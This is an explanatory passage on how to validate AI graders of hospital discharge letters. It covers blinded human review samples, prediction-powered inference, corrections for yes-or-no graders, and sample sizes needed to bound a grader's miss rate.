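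Results from a mixed sample need to be weighted by how many answers the grader passes and rejects overall, because the sample rarely has the same proportions as the full set. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data-analysis agents, had people check 225 answers that a grader had marked correct and 225 that it had marked incorrect, without seeing its verdicts. They disagreed with 22 of the passes and 9 of the rejections. Agreement was 93%, and the grader had rejected 216 of the 238 wrong answers in the sample, or 91%. If the grader passed 900 of every 1,000 answers in normal use, then at the same error rates about 88 of those 900 would be wrong, along with 96 of the 100 it rejected. It would therefore reject only 96 of 184 wrong answers, or 52%.

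### The Broiler Chicken order

Lawyers have used a design like this for years because they often use computers to search millions of emails for evidence. In American civil cases, each side must hand over the documents that the other side requests, but the side doing the searching has little reason to look hard for documents that damage its own case. In January 2018, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered the parties in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* to validate their searches with a blinded sample.

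When a party has used software to exclude documents, the order divides its collection into three piles and sets a sample size for each:

- 500 documents that the review identified as responsive
- 500 that a person read and judged non-responsive
- 2,000 that the software excluded and nobody read.

The party combines all 3,000 documents into one sample "with no indication" of their source or earlier coding. A lawyer who knows the subject then judges each one. The other side and a court-appointed special master receive a table of the verdicts and copies of any responsive documents the search missed, except legally privileged ones. If the sample shows that many important documents remain unfound, the search must continue.

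The order uses the sample to estimate recall, the lawyers' term for a detection rate. Here it is the share of all responsive documents that the search found. The calculation multiplies the size of each pile by the responsive share of its sample. The example below uses invented pile sizes and results.

| Pile | Size | Sampled | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
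| Identified as responsive | 100,000 | 500 | 450 | 90,000 |
| Rejected by a person | 100,000 | 500 | 25 | 5,000 |
| Excluded by software | 800,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 16,000 |

Estimated recall is 90,000 / (90,000 + 5,000 + 16,000), or 81%. The 16,000 comes from the last sample, in which each of the 40 responsive documents represents 400 in the pile. If the lawyer knew which documents the software had excluded and deferred to it by marking 20 of those 40 as not responsive, the estimate would rise to 87%. The lawyer also works for the party doing the search, which would have to pay for further searching, so the blinding protects against self-interest as well as automation bias.

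A hospital could sort its documents into the same three piles: flagged documents where a doctor confirmed a critical error, flagged documents that a doctor cleared, and documents that the grader passed. The second pile would contain any errors that the grader caught but the doctor dismissed.

The order's standard for success would not suit a hospital. It describes recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate search, though the figure alone doesn't settle the matter, because missed documents may be duplicates or of marginal interest. An overdose missed in one patient's letter is not duplicated in another's. The order also relies on the judgement of one expert, who is allowed to have worked on the original search and so may recognise some of the documents.

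### How often readers disagree and miss things

Blinding makes a reviewer's verdict independent of the grader's, but not necessarily correct. In *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), six people sorted 1,150 web documents by subject, type and difficulty. Each person agreed more with two language models than with the other people. This can happen even if the people didn't copy the models and the models aren't excellent. Suppose two people each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a model answers 95% correctly, and their errors are independent. The two people will agree with each other on 68% of the questions, and each will agree with the model on 77%. Low agreement between people therefore limits how accurately they can measure a good grader.

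Documents written by experts contain errors too. In the clinician-written notes that Fox and colleagues repaired, models found an average of 7 to 11 material discrepancies per note, depending on the collection. A hospital that used such notes as an answer key would sometimes mark the grader's correct verdicts as wrong.

Review is also harder when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more targets as the targets become rarer. He noted that about 0.4% of women screened in North America have breast cancer, so even if a machine safely screened out half of them, the rate among the rest would rise only to 0.8%. His evidence concerns images, and reading discharge letters is a different task, but a reviewer who has read 80 sound letters in a row may well read the next one less carefully.

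Mixing the passed and flagged documents also helps here. In the example of 1,000 documents, a reader given 100 passed documents would expect to find one critical error. Adding all 20 flagged documents raises the expected total to about 11 in 120, or 9%. The organiser can also add a few documents with planted errors, which keeps readers alert and measures how many errors each reader misses. The organiser must leave these planted-error documents out when estimating the grader's miss rate.

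Human reviewers are unlikely to have all the same weaknesses as the grader. Fox and colleagues note that physicians in a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues (2025) caught omissions about as often as factual errors. A second reading by a person should therefore be especially useful for finding the omissions that graders miss.

### Estimating what both readers missed

Two independent readers make it possible to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose that, after adjudication, reader A has found 30 genuine errors and reader B has found 24, with 20 in common. Together they have found 30 + 24 − 20 = 34 different errors.

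Reader B found 20 of A's 30 errors, which suggests that B finds about two thirds of all errors. If B's 24 errors are two thirds of the total, the total is 36. In general,

estimated total = (A's errors × B's errors) / errors in common = (30 × 24) / 20 = 36.

The readers have therefore found 34 of an estimated 36 errors. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

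The calculation assumes that B is no more likely to find an error A found than one A missed. Real errors differ in difficulty. Suppose 16 of the errors are so obvious that both readers always find them. That leaves 14 harder errors found by A and 8 found by B, with 4 in common, so the estimate for the harder errors alone is (14 × 8) / 4 = 28. Adding the 16 obvious errors gives a total of 44, not 36, from the same results. Combining easy and hard errors gives the lower estimate because the easy ones increase the overlap, which makes the readers seem more thorough than they are.

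Shared blind spots are worse, because the results don't reveal them. If neither reader knows that a certain antibiotic strengthens the effect of warfarin, neither will notice when a letter prescribes both. If the documents contained 14 such errors, the true total would be 50, but the readers would still find 30 and 24 errors, with 20 in common, and the formula would still give 36. They would believe they had found 94% of the errors when they had found 68%. Choosing readers with different training, such as a doctor and a pharmacist, reduces this risk. But if each reader looks for different errors, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high.

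If both readers saw the grader's output, they would tend to find the errors it flagged and overlook those it missed, creating the kind of blind spot the hospital is trying to find. Their findings would overlap more, so the estimated number of missed errors would fall even though neither reader was reading any better.

### Why routine work is different

In routine work, the aim is to send out correct documents, and a grader's comments may help. For example, a doctor told that a letter omits an allergy can check this in seconds. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports a study from the society's journal in which AI support improved radiologists' detection of breast cancer.

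The way a model's output is presented can also reduce automation bias. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating based on the average assessment of three other models acting as graders. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

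That result supports showing grades to doctors, but not to the people who validate the grades. The trial tested whether physicians did better with the traffic light, and blinded reviewers scored their answers. If those reviewers had also seen the traffic light, a wrong green light could have misled both them and the physicians, and the reviewers would have counted the mistake as a success.

A hospital can get some of both benefits by having doctors record their own verdict before they see the grader's comments. But doctors who receive only flagged documents know that the grader objected to every one, and their verdicts can't show whether it was right to pass the others. The hospital still needs a separate, blinded sample that includes documents the grader passed.

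## How many human labels does an average score need?

The size of that blinded sample depends on what the hospital wants to learn from it. The easiest thing to estimate is an average, such as the mean score of all its discharge letters or the share that are faulty. The grader has already scored every letter, so doctors only need to find out how far off its scores are on average. To do this, they score a random subset of the letters, and each score they give is a human label.

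Many evaluations skip this step. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most either treat the grader's output as the truth or rely on rough fixes, such as combining several prompts.

### The grader's average plus a correction

Suppose a grader scores 10,000 letters from 1 to 5, and its average is 4.2. Doctors then score a random 100 of the letters without seeing the grader's scores. On those 100, the doctors average 3.7 and the grader averages 4.3, so the doctors' scores are 0.6 lower. The corrected estimate for all the letters is 4.2 − 0.6 = 3.6. In general,

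estimate = grader's average on all letters + average of (human score − grader's score) on the subset.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its current name and extended it to many other statistics. Survey statisticians already knew the version for averages as the difference estimator.

The estimate is slightly lower than the doctors' average of 3.7 because the method adjusts for which letters were drawn. The grader's average score was 4.3 for the subset and 4.2 for all the letters, which suggests that the random draw included slightly better letters than usual.

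Let G be the grader's average score on all the letters, and H the average that doctors would give if they read every one. In a random subset, the expected difference between the human and grader scores is H − G. Adding the subset's average difference to G therefore gives an estimate with expected value G + (H − G) = H, so the bias disappears on average, whatever its cause. For example, the grader might add 0.6 points to every letter, or two points to the 30% of letters that its own model family drafted. The average difference is −0.6 in both cases, so the expected correction is the same.

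The cause does affect how many labels the hospital needs. The 95% margin of error is

± 1.96 × √(s_d² / n + s_g² / N),

where s_d is the standard deviation of the human-minus-grader differences, s_g is that of the grader's scores, n is the number of human labels and N is the number of graded letters. If s_d is 0.6 and s_g is 1, then 100 labels give a margin of 0.12. If the doctors' own scores also have a standard deviation of 1, their average alone would have a margin of 0.20, and they would need about 270 labels to match the corrected estimate. But a grader that adds two points to 30% of the letters has an s_d of 0.92 even if it is otherwise perfect. The margin is then 0.18, hardly better than with the doctors alone.

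If the differences vary more than the doctors' scores do, the correction makes the estimate worse than ignoring the grader. A refinement called PPI++ prevents this by giving the grader a weight, λ:

estimate = human average on the subset + λ × (grader's average on all letters − grader's average on the subset).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and λ = 0 gives the human average. The analyst chooses the λ that gives the smallest margin. If the grader is useless, that λ will be close to zero.

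Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, used this method to estimate how many of the top four results in a shopping search were relevant. With 30 human-labelled searches, the standard error was 4.45. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 searches reduced it to 3.50, about what 49 human-labelled searches would give on their own. The verdicts cost $946, but 3,000 searches would have reduced the error almost as much, because beyond about 100 model-graded searches per human-labelled one, most of the uncertainty came from the small human sample.

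### Correcting a yes-or-no grader

A grader that only flags or passes letters makes two kinds of error that partly cancel out. False alarms raise the flagged share, and misses lower it:

flagged share = detection rate × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share).

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

If the grader flags 10% of letters, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%, the true share of faulty letters is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 6.7%. Out of 3,000 letters, 200 would be faulty. The grader would flag 160 of those and 140 of the 2,800 sound ones, for a total of 300, or 10%.

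Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model-based graders and shows how to include the uncertainty in the two rates. The hospital needs to include that uncertainty because it has to estimate the rates too. If it measured them on 100 faulty and 100 sound letters, each of the following combinations would be plausible.

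| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Estimated true share |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 80% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 70% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 90% | 5.9% |
| 2% | 80% | 10.3% |
| 9% | 80% | 1.4% |

With 10,000 graded letters, the margin around the 6.7% is 0.8 percentage points if the two rates are treated as exact, and about 5.4 points if their uncertainty is included. Nearly all of the larger margin comes from the false-alarm rate, because it applies to the 93% of letters that are sound. The hospital should therefore label more sound letters than faulty ones. The allocation rule that Lee and colleagues derive gives a ratio of 4.5 to 1 here, which would cut the margin to about 4.4 points with the same 200 labels.

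In the paper's simulations, with 1,000 graded items and 200 human labels, intervals based on the grader's raw verdicts almost never contained the true share. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as they should.

If the human labels come from a random subset of the letters, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the yes-or-no correction. Chen, Lu and colleagues proved this for large samples in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). The table applies their formulas to the same grader, with doctors labelling 1,500 random letters and the grader scoring another 10,000.

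| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---:|
| Yes-or-no correction | ±1.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±1.4 points |
| Human labels alone | ±1.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±1.0 point |

Two of the three methods that use the grader do worse than the doctors alone. Similarly, Lee and colleagues assessed seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and found that none, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough for the yes-or-no correction to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is easier to grade.

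The hospital can reuse the yes-or-no correction on a new batch with a different share of faulty letters, as long as the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference would need fresh labels for the new batch.

However, the two rates may change. Both rose sharply when Fox and colleagues moved their single-call grader from planted omissions to real clinical notes. The grader flagged about 58% of the real notes. Correcting that figure with the planted-error rates of 37% and 6% gives an impossible estimate that 168% of the notes had omissions, whereas the audit had found omissions in 33%.

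### How many labels a grader can replace

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the calculation around to help researchers plan a study. Let n* be the number of labels they would need with people alone, and R² the squared correlation between the human scores and those predicted from the grader's. An R² of 0 means the grader is no help in predicting human scores, and 1 means it predicts them perfectly. Rearranged, Kim's formula for the number of human labels is

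n = n* (1 − R²) / (1 − R² × n*/N).

If an average based on human labels alone would need 200 of them, R² is 0.70 and the grader scores 2,000 documents, then n = 60 / 0.93, which rounds up to 65. Combining 65 human labels with the 2,000 grader scores therefore gives an average as precise as one from 200 human labels alone. The table lists how many human labels are needed to match 200 at other values.

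| R² | 400 graded documents | 2,000 graded documents | Unlimited |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 178 | 164 | 160 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 125 | 120 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

The last column gives the minimum number of human labels, n*(1 − R²). Grading more documents with the model can't reduce the number further, because the grader's scores leave a share 1 − R² of the variation in human scores unexplained.

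Researchers have to estimate R² from a pilot study before they start, and if the pilot overestimates it, they will collect too few labels. If they plan for 0.7 and collect 65 labels, but the true value is 0.4, their estimate will be only as precise as one from 106 human labels alone. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value.

The formula also assumes that the human scores are right. Prediction-powered inference corrects the grader's average towards what the doctors would have said. If the doctors miss 30% of the faulty letters and never flag a sound one, the estimated share of faulty letters will therefore be 30% too low. If the doctors can see the grader's scores, automation bias will also make the correction too small.

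### Labelling more where the grader is weak

A grader may predict doctors' scores well for some documents and badly for others. Where it predicts well, another human label adds little, so researchers can estimate the average score more precisely on the same budget by labelling more of the documents where it predicts badly. They then have to weight each label by the inverse of its document's chance of selection, or the heavily sampled documents would count too much.

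Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 documents, one with an R² of 0.8 and the other with 0.3. Matching the precision of 200 labels takes at least 94, with 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 102. Taking most of the labels from the wrong group is much worse. A design with 150 labels from the first group and 45 from the second is no more precise than the one with 94.

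The gain over equal sampling is usually modest. In Kim's comparisons, it reached 12.9% when the two values were 0.8 and 0.1, and was just over 2% when they were 0.6 and 0.3.

### When a grader can't save more than half

An R² of 0.7 may be out of reach when the model that wrote the documents is as good as the grader. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied yes-or-no verdicts on a model's answers. They showed that R² cannot exceed 0.5 if the grader agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the model answers correctly. They also proved that no unbiased method based on a random subset of labels can beat prediction-powered inference with the best λ. A grader that meets this condition on agreement can therefore save at most half of the human labels, however many answers it grades.

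For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the grader judges 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly. In the best case, the grader catches all 100 wrong answers, and its 100 errors are all false alarms. It then flags 200 answers, half of which are wrong. R² is 0.44, so the grader saves at most 44% of the labels. If it instead misses 50 wrong answers and raises 50 false alarms, R² falls to 0.20.

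When errors are rare, a grader needs extremely high agreement to exceed this limit. In the opening example, 98% of the 1,000 documents were sound, and three of the imaginary graders agreed with the truth 98% of the time. The grader that flagged nothing would save no labels. The one that caught half of the critical errors would save at most 24% of the labels, and the one that caught them all would save at most 49%.

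Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on MT-Bench. With yes-or-no verdicts, model grading could cut the number of human labels needed by more than half only when leading models graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Divekar's result also falls within the limit, since 30 human labels combined with Claude's verdicts were as useful as about 49 human labels alone.

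The limit does not apply if checking an answer is much easier than producing it. In an extension of the theorem, a grader that makes half as many mistakes as the model could cut the number of labels needed to as little as a quarter. A grader may well reach that accuracy when it only has to compare the dose in a letter with the doctor's order. The evidence on omissions suggests it is less likely to do so when it has to notice what the letter leaves out.

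### Comparing systems when agreement looks good

Organisations often want to compare two averages, for instance to decide which of two models writes better letters. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents evalstats, a free software package that applies prediction-powered inference to such comparisons. Arawjo advises researchers to

- collect at least 30 human labels for each condition, meaning each model, prompt or group in the comparison, and never fewer than 15
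- choose the documents for labelling at random
- adjust the grader's prompt only on separate documents, because tuning it on the labelled ones makes its errors look smaller than they are
- apply the correction however good the agreement looks.

Good agreement can make false findings more likely. Arawjo simulated comparisons between equally good systems scored by a biased grader. When the scores were ratings from 1 to 5, ordinary statistical tests on the grader's raw scores produced the most false findings at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". This is probably because a grader with little random error gives very precise averages, so even a small bias towards one system looks statistically significant.

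Arawjo also tested the method on 860 real student essays on four topics. Trained raters had scored every essay, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). On a sample of 30 essays per topic, the average score of six graders had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the raters' scores, which is usually considered "substantial agreement". Yet the graders' raw scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because the graders overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points. After correction with the human scores for the 120 sampled essays, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Over 300 random draws of the sample, the corrected analysis would have led to a false finding 3.7% of the time.

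In another example, with simulated data, a new prompt made the text better but shorter. The real improvement was 1.5 points on a 25-point scale, but the raw scores showed no difference because the grader preferred longer text. With 15 human labels per condition, the corrected estimate was 1.43 points (interval 0.53 to 2.32), even though the software had no information about the length bias. Over 60 random selections of the labelled items, the corrected estimate averaged 1.46 points, and the correction reversed the verdict in about 63% of the selections.

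Arawjo considers a grader worth using when R² is at least 0.4. In the simulations, an R² of 0.4 made each human label count for about one and a half. Below 0.2, the gain was too small to justify the effort.

Thirty labels are far too few to measure rare errors. If 2% of letters contain a critical error, a random sample of 30 has a 55% chance of containing none. A grader that passes everything would then agree with the doctors on all 30 letters. The correction would be zero, and the hospital would estimate that no letters contain a critical error, with a margin of error of zero. Arawjo acknowledges that evalstats doesn't yet guard against perfect agreement in a small sample, and suggests adding two invented disagreements per condition, one in each direction.

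### A correct average with errors in the passed pile

More labels will fix the estimated share of faulty letters, but they won't change the grader's verdict on any individual letter. In the example of 3,000 letters, the correction lowers the estimate from 10% to the true 6.7%. The grader still passes 2,700 letters, 40 of them faulty, and the hospital can't tell from the average which 40 they are.

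The average can be right without any correction. In the opening example, the grader that flagged 10 documents with critical errors and 10 sound ones out of 1,000 correctly estimated the share with critical errors at 2%, but it passed 10 of the 20 documents that had them. To put an upper limit on the errors a grader misses, people have to check a sample of the documents it passed.

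## How many documents must people re-read before a passing score can be trusted?

The number of documents people must re-read depends mainly on how many critical errors the sample contains. Hospital staff could re-read a thousand letters and learn very little about their grader's detection rate if only three had a critical error.

### Catching every known error

Suppose experts have found *n* letters that contain a critical error, drawn at random from all such letters. A grader with detection rate *d* would flag all of them with probability dⁿ. A grader that detects 95% of critical errors would flag 20 out of 20 letters 36% of the time, so that result is weak evidence of a detection rate above 95%. It would flag 59 out of 59 less than 5% of the time, and a worse grader would do so even less often. If a grader flags all 59, the hospital can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that its detection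 rate is at least 95%.

Setting dⁿ to at most 0.05 gives the general rule, the zero-miss bound:

n ≥ log 0.05 / log d.

A hospital that wants to allow one miss has to add the probability of exactly one miss, so the condition becomes dⁿ + n(1 − d)dⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05. The table shows how many known errors each test needs at 95% confidence. The last column shows how many randomly chosen letters people would have to read, on average, to find enough errors for the no-miss test if 2% of letters contain an error.

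| Detection rate to show | No misses | One miss allowed | Two misses allowed | Letters to read, no misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 | 700 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 1,450 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 2,950 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 14,950 |

*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) uses the same calculation to decide when lawyers may stop searching a collection of documents. Its results for a target of 80% include the 14, 22 and 30 in the first row.

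If a check finds no misses among *n* known errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) applies it to a small human check of a grader's apparent false alarms. Reviewers read 25 of them and found that none were genuine false alarms, but the rate of genuine ones could still be as high as about 12%.

The no-miss test often fails good graders. A grader that detects 98% of critical errors would catch all 59 only 30% of the time, and one that detects 99% would fail almost half the time. With 93 known errors and one miss allowed, these graders would pass 44% and 76% of the time. A hospital that can collect more known errors is therefore less likely to reject a good grader, with the same protection against approving a bad one.

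### One grader and 10,000 letters

Random reading ignores what the grader has already found. In the next example, 200 of 10,000 letters contain a critical error.

| | Critical error | Sound | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Flagged** | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |
| **Passed** | 20 | 8,980 | 9,000 |
| **Total** | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 8.4%. Doctors read every flagged letter as part of their normal work, so the hospital knows about the 180 flagged errors but not the other 20.

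Suppose doctors re-read 300 of the passed letters, chosen at random. Each of the 20 bad letters has a 1 in 30 chance of being in the sample, so the probability that the doctors find none of them is about (29/30)²⁰, or 51%. By the rule of three, a clean sample of 300 is consistent with errors in up to 1% of the passed pile, which is 90 letters. If 90 bad letters had passed, the grader would have caught 180 of 270 critical errors, so the clean sample only shows a detection rate of at least 67%.

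To support a detection rate of 95%, the hospital has to show that the grader missed at most nine errors, since 180/189 is just above 95% and 180/190 is just below it. The sample must therefore be large enough that it would almost certainly contain at least one bad letter if there were ten:

(1 − n/9,000)¹⁰ ≤ 0.05.

This means people must re-read about 2,330 letters and find no critical errors. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) proposes essentially the same test for researchers who use software to find every study on a question. That version uses the exact probabilities for sampling without replacement, which hardly changes the number here.

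The grader in the example detects only 90%, so it should fail, and it almost certainly would. A sample of 2,330 would contain about five of its 20 misses. Finding five would still let the hospital conclude with 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least 83%.

The hospital also needs to count the critical errors in the flagged pile, because a low error rate among passed letters, here 0.22%, doesn't guarantee a high detection rate. Suppose another hospital's grader also leaves 20 errors among 9,000 passed letters, but its flagged pile contains only 20 errors. Its passed letters have the same 0.22% error rate, yet its detection rate is only 50%. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen criticise rules that stop a search after a long run of irrelevant documents partly for this reason.

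### Why the flag saves so few labels

The previous section described how a grader's scores can reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate an average. This grader would help very little with a simple random sample. For two yes-or-no variables, R² comes directly from the table above:

R² = (180 × 8,980 − 820 × 20)² / (1,000 × 9,000 × 200 × 9,800) = 0.145.

By Kim's formula, the hospital would still need at least 85% as many labels as it would without the grader, mostly because of the 820 false alarms. Even a grader that caught all 200 errors would have an R² of only 0.18 if it still flagged 1,000 letters.

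The flag is more useful for choosing which letters to read. If doctors read equal numbers of flagged and passed letters and weight the results by the size of each pile, they need only about a third as many labels to estimate the share of letters with a critical error. However, this puts half the labels in the flagged pile, and the uncertainty about the detection rate comes from the passed pile.

### Planted errors

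The hospital can avoid most of the reading by planting critical errors in copies of error-free letters and running the grader on both versions, as in the tests on clinical notes. If the grader catches all 59 planted errors, this gives the same bound on its miss rate as catching all 59 errors that people found by reading about 2,950 letters. The bound applies only to errors like those planted.

The hospital also has to confirm that each planted error is really there. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from clinical notes, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Often the fact still appeared elsewhere, or the edited note no longer read naturally. At that rate, a hospital would need about 105 attempts to get 59 usable omissions.

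The original documents may contain errors of their own. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, 22 of the 25 apparent false alarms were correct, because the grader had flagged a real error other than the planted one. A hospital that doesn't check the supposedly sound originals will underestimate its grader's accuracy.

Natural errors come in a different mix, so the hospital should set a separate bound for each kind. A grader could catch all 59 wrong doses but only half of all omissions. If omissions made up 54% of natural critical errors, that grader would detect at most 73% of the total.

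Planted or collected errors are especially useful when an organisation makes a grader more lenient. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes how MagicSchool, an educational AI company, adjusted 21 graders raising too many false alarms. The company used a pool of severe failures to check that the adjusted graders still caught the worst cases. Such a pool covers only the kinds of failure its makers have seen or imagined, so people still have to read some of the documents the graders pass.

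### Sampling near the pass mark

A letter that barely passed seems more likely to contain an error than one with a perfect score. If so, doctors will find more errors by concentrating on letters near the pass mark.

In the example, suppose 15 of the 20 missed errors are in the 2,000 letters closest to the mark. Doctors who read 1,500 of those and 830 of the 7,000 higher-scoring letters would find about 12 errors, compared with five in a simple random sample of the same size. To estimate the total, they would count each error found near the mark as 1.3 errors and each error found in the higher-scoring letters as 8.4, because they read a much smaller share of that group.

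But this plan weakens the bound if the errors the grader misses are not in letters that score near the mark. For example, a grader that misreads "once a day" as "twice a day" could give a perfect score to a letter containing that overdose. If ten missed errors were all among the high-scoring letters, the 830 readings would include none of them 28% of the time, instead of 5%. To restore the 5% limit, the hospital would have to read about 1,810 of the 7,000 high-scoring letters, which would raise the total to about 3,310.

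Sampling more heavily near the pass mark is therefore a good way to find and correct errors, but a guarantee based on few re-read letters requires evidence that the misses are concentrated there. Every passed letter must also have some chance of being selected. If doctors never read the letters with perfect scores, weighting cannot correct for the errors in those letters.

### Stopping early

Reading in stages can save work, because a very bad grader will fail early and a very good one may pass early. The stopping rules have to be set before anyone sees a result.

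Suppose a hospital plans to test a grader on 59 known errors, the grader misses one, and the hospital then extends the test to 93 errors and allows one miss in total. Either test alone would approve a grader with a detection rate of just under 95% about 5% of the time. Extending the test after a miss raises this to 7.5%, because the grader gets two chances to pass. A valid two-stage plan has to be slightly stricter at each stage. For example, the hospital could approve the grader after 65 known errors with no misses, or after 107 with at most one. The overall chance of wrongly approving such a grader would then be just under 5%.

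Repeatedly taking small samples from the passed pile causes a larger problem. A hospital might re-read 300 passed letters, adjust the prompt if it finds an error, and repeat until a sample contains no errors. If the adjustments make no difference, the grader in the example has a 51% chance of passing the first time, 76% within two attempts and 88% within three. Lewis and colleagues describe a similar practice in legal searches, called "accept on zero", and show that such repeated testing gives overoptimistic results.

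Lewis and colleagues' own rule fixes the requirement in advance. Reviewers draw a random sample that contains, say, 30 relevant documents, and the main search continues until it has found 28 of them. They also found that a very small sample can increase the total work. With 14 relevant documents, the search must find every one, including the hardest to find. On one topic, the most laborious of 100 simulated searches took 14 times as much work with a sample of 14 as with a sample of 30.

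### Readers who miss errors

All these numbers assume that the readers catch every critical error in the letters they re-read. If they catch only a share *r*, the probability that they find nothing among *K* bad letters is about

(1 − r × n/9,000)ᴷ.

If doctors catch 80% of critical errors, the hospital needs about 2,910 letters (2,330 ÷ 0.8). A clean sample of 300 would then show a detection rate of at least 62%, down from 67%.

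The hospital can estimate *r* by planting errors in the readers' pile. If the readers catch 24 of 30, the estimate is 80%, but the true figure could be as low as 64%. To be cautious, the hospital should use the lower figure, which raises the required sample to about 3,600. Since each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, the combined result holds with at least 90% confidence.

Dividing by *r* only works if the readers catch the errors the grader missed as often as they catch the planted ones. If a drug interaction is so obscure that both the grader and the doctors miss it, having the doctors re-read more letters won't reveal it.

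Readers can also wrongly label a sound letter critical, and under a rule that allows no misses, one such mistake would fail a good grader. Lewis and colleagues make the same objection to rules that require a search to find every sampled document. Before counting an apparent miss, the hospital should have an adjudicator confirm it without seeing the grader's verdict.

### Separate bounds for length, author and order

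A grader can pass an overall test and still be unsafe for some letters. If its own model family drafted a fifth of the letters, a random set of 59 critical errors will include about 12 from letters that family drafted. Catching all 12 only shows that the grader detects at least 78% of the errors in those letters, so self-preference bias could still be causing it to miss up to 22%.

The hospital therefore needs enough known errors in each group that a bias might affect. If it divides letters by length (short, medium or long) and by whether the grader's model family drafted them, it has six groups and needs 354 known errors, 59 in each. At 2% prevalence, finding them by random reading would take at least 17,700 letters, and more if some groups are small.

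Even then, running six tests raises the chance that at least one group wrongly passes. If the detection rate were just below 95% in every group, that chance would be about 26%. Keeping it to 5% requires 94 known errors per group, or 564 in all.

The hospital can reduce the number by setting bounds for length and authorship separately. The same 177 known errors, 59 of each length, would cover both if at least 59 came from each type of author. The hospital would then miss a problem that appears only when length and authorship combine, such as leniency towards long letters written by models in the grader's own family.

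The hospital can test the effect of order without extra reading by running the same known errors through the grader again, with the criteria or the texts in a different order. This only requires more calls to the model. If the hospital always uses one fixed order, it needs a bound only for that order.

Subgroups are even harder to test by re-reading the passed pile. Suppose five models each drafted a fifth of the 10,000 letters, with identical results. Each model's letters would include 36 critical errors that the grader caught and 1,800 letters that it passed. To show a detection rate of at least 95% for each model, the hospital would have to rule out two or more misses in each group, which means re-reading about 1,400 of the 1,800 passed letters. Across the five groups, doctors would re-read about 7,000 of the 9,000 passed letters, so the grader would save very little work. Most organisations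 can realistically set a separate bound for each group only by planting errors and using a sample of natural errors to check that the planted ones are representative.

### When to repeat the check

A bound applies only to the grader version, prompt, pass mark and mix of documents used to estimate it, because changing any of these can change the detection rate.

When the grader's version or prompt changes, the hospital can run the new grader on the letters that people have already read. This takes little extra work because the labels are still valid, but the results can mislead. In the example, most of the known errors are the 180 that the old grader caught. A new grader that also catches all 180 may be worse at finding the kinds of error that the old one missed. Developers who use these letters to adjust the prompt also need new letters for the final test.

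People need to do a new round of reading whenever the mix of documents changes, for example because the hospital adopts another drafting model, opens a new department or starts sending longer letters. When Fox and colleagues moved from their planted-error benchmark to notes from commercial AI scribes, none of the pass marks they had set on the benchmark still worked.

Spreading the re-reading over time helps detect gradual changes. Re-reading 45 passed letters a week comes to about 2,340 a year, roughly the number needed in the example. If 20 of the 9,000 letters contained errors, the doctors would find one about every ten weeks. The readings can be combined into one bound only if the grader, the prompt and the mix of letters stay the same all year.

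### How lawyers and systematic reviewers test for misses

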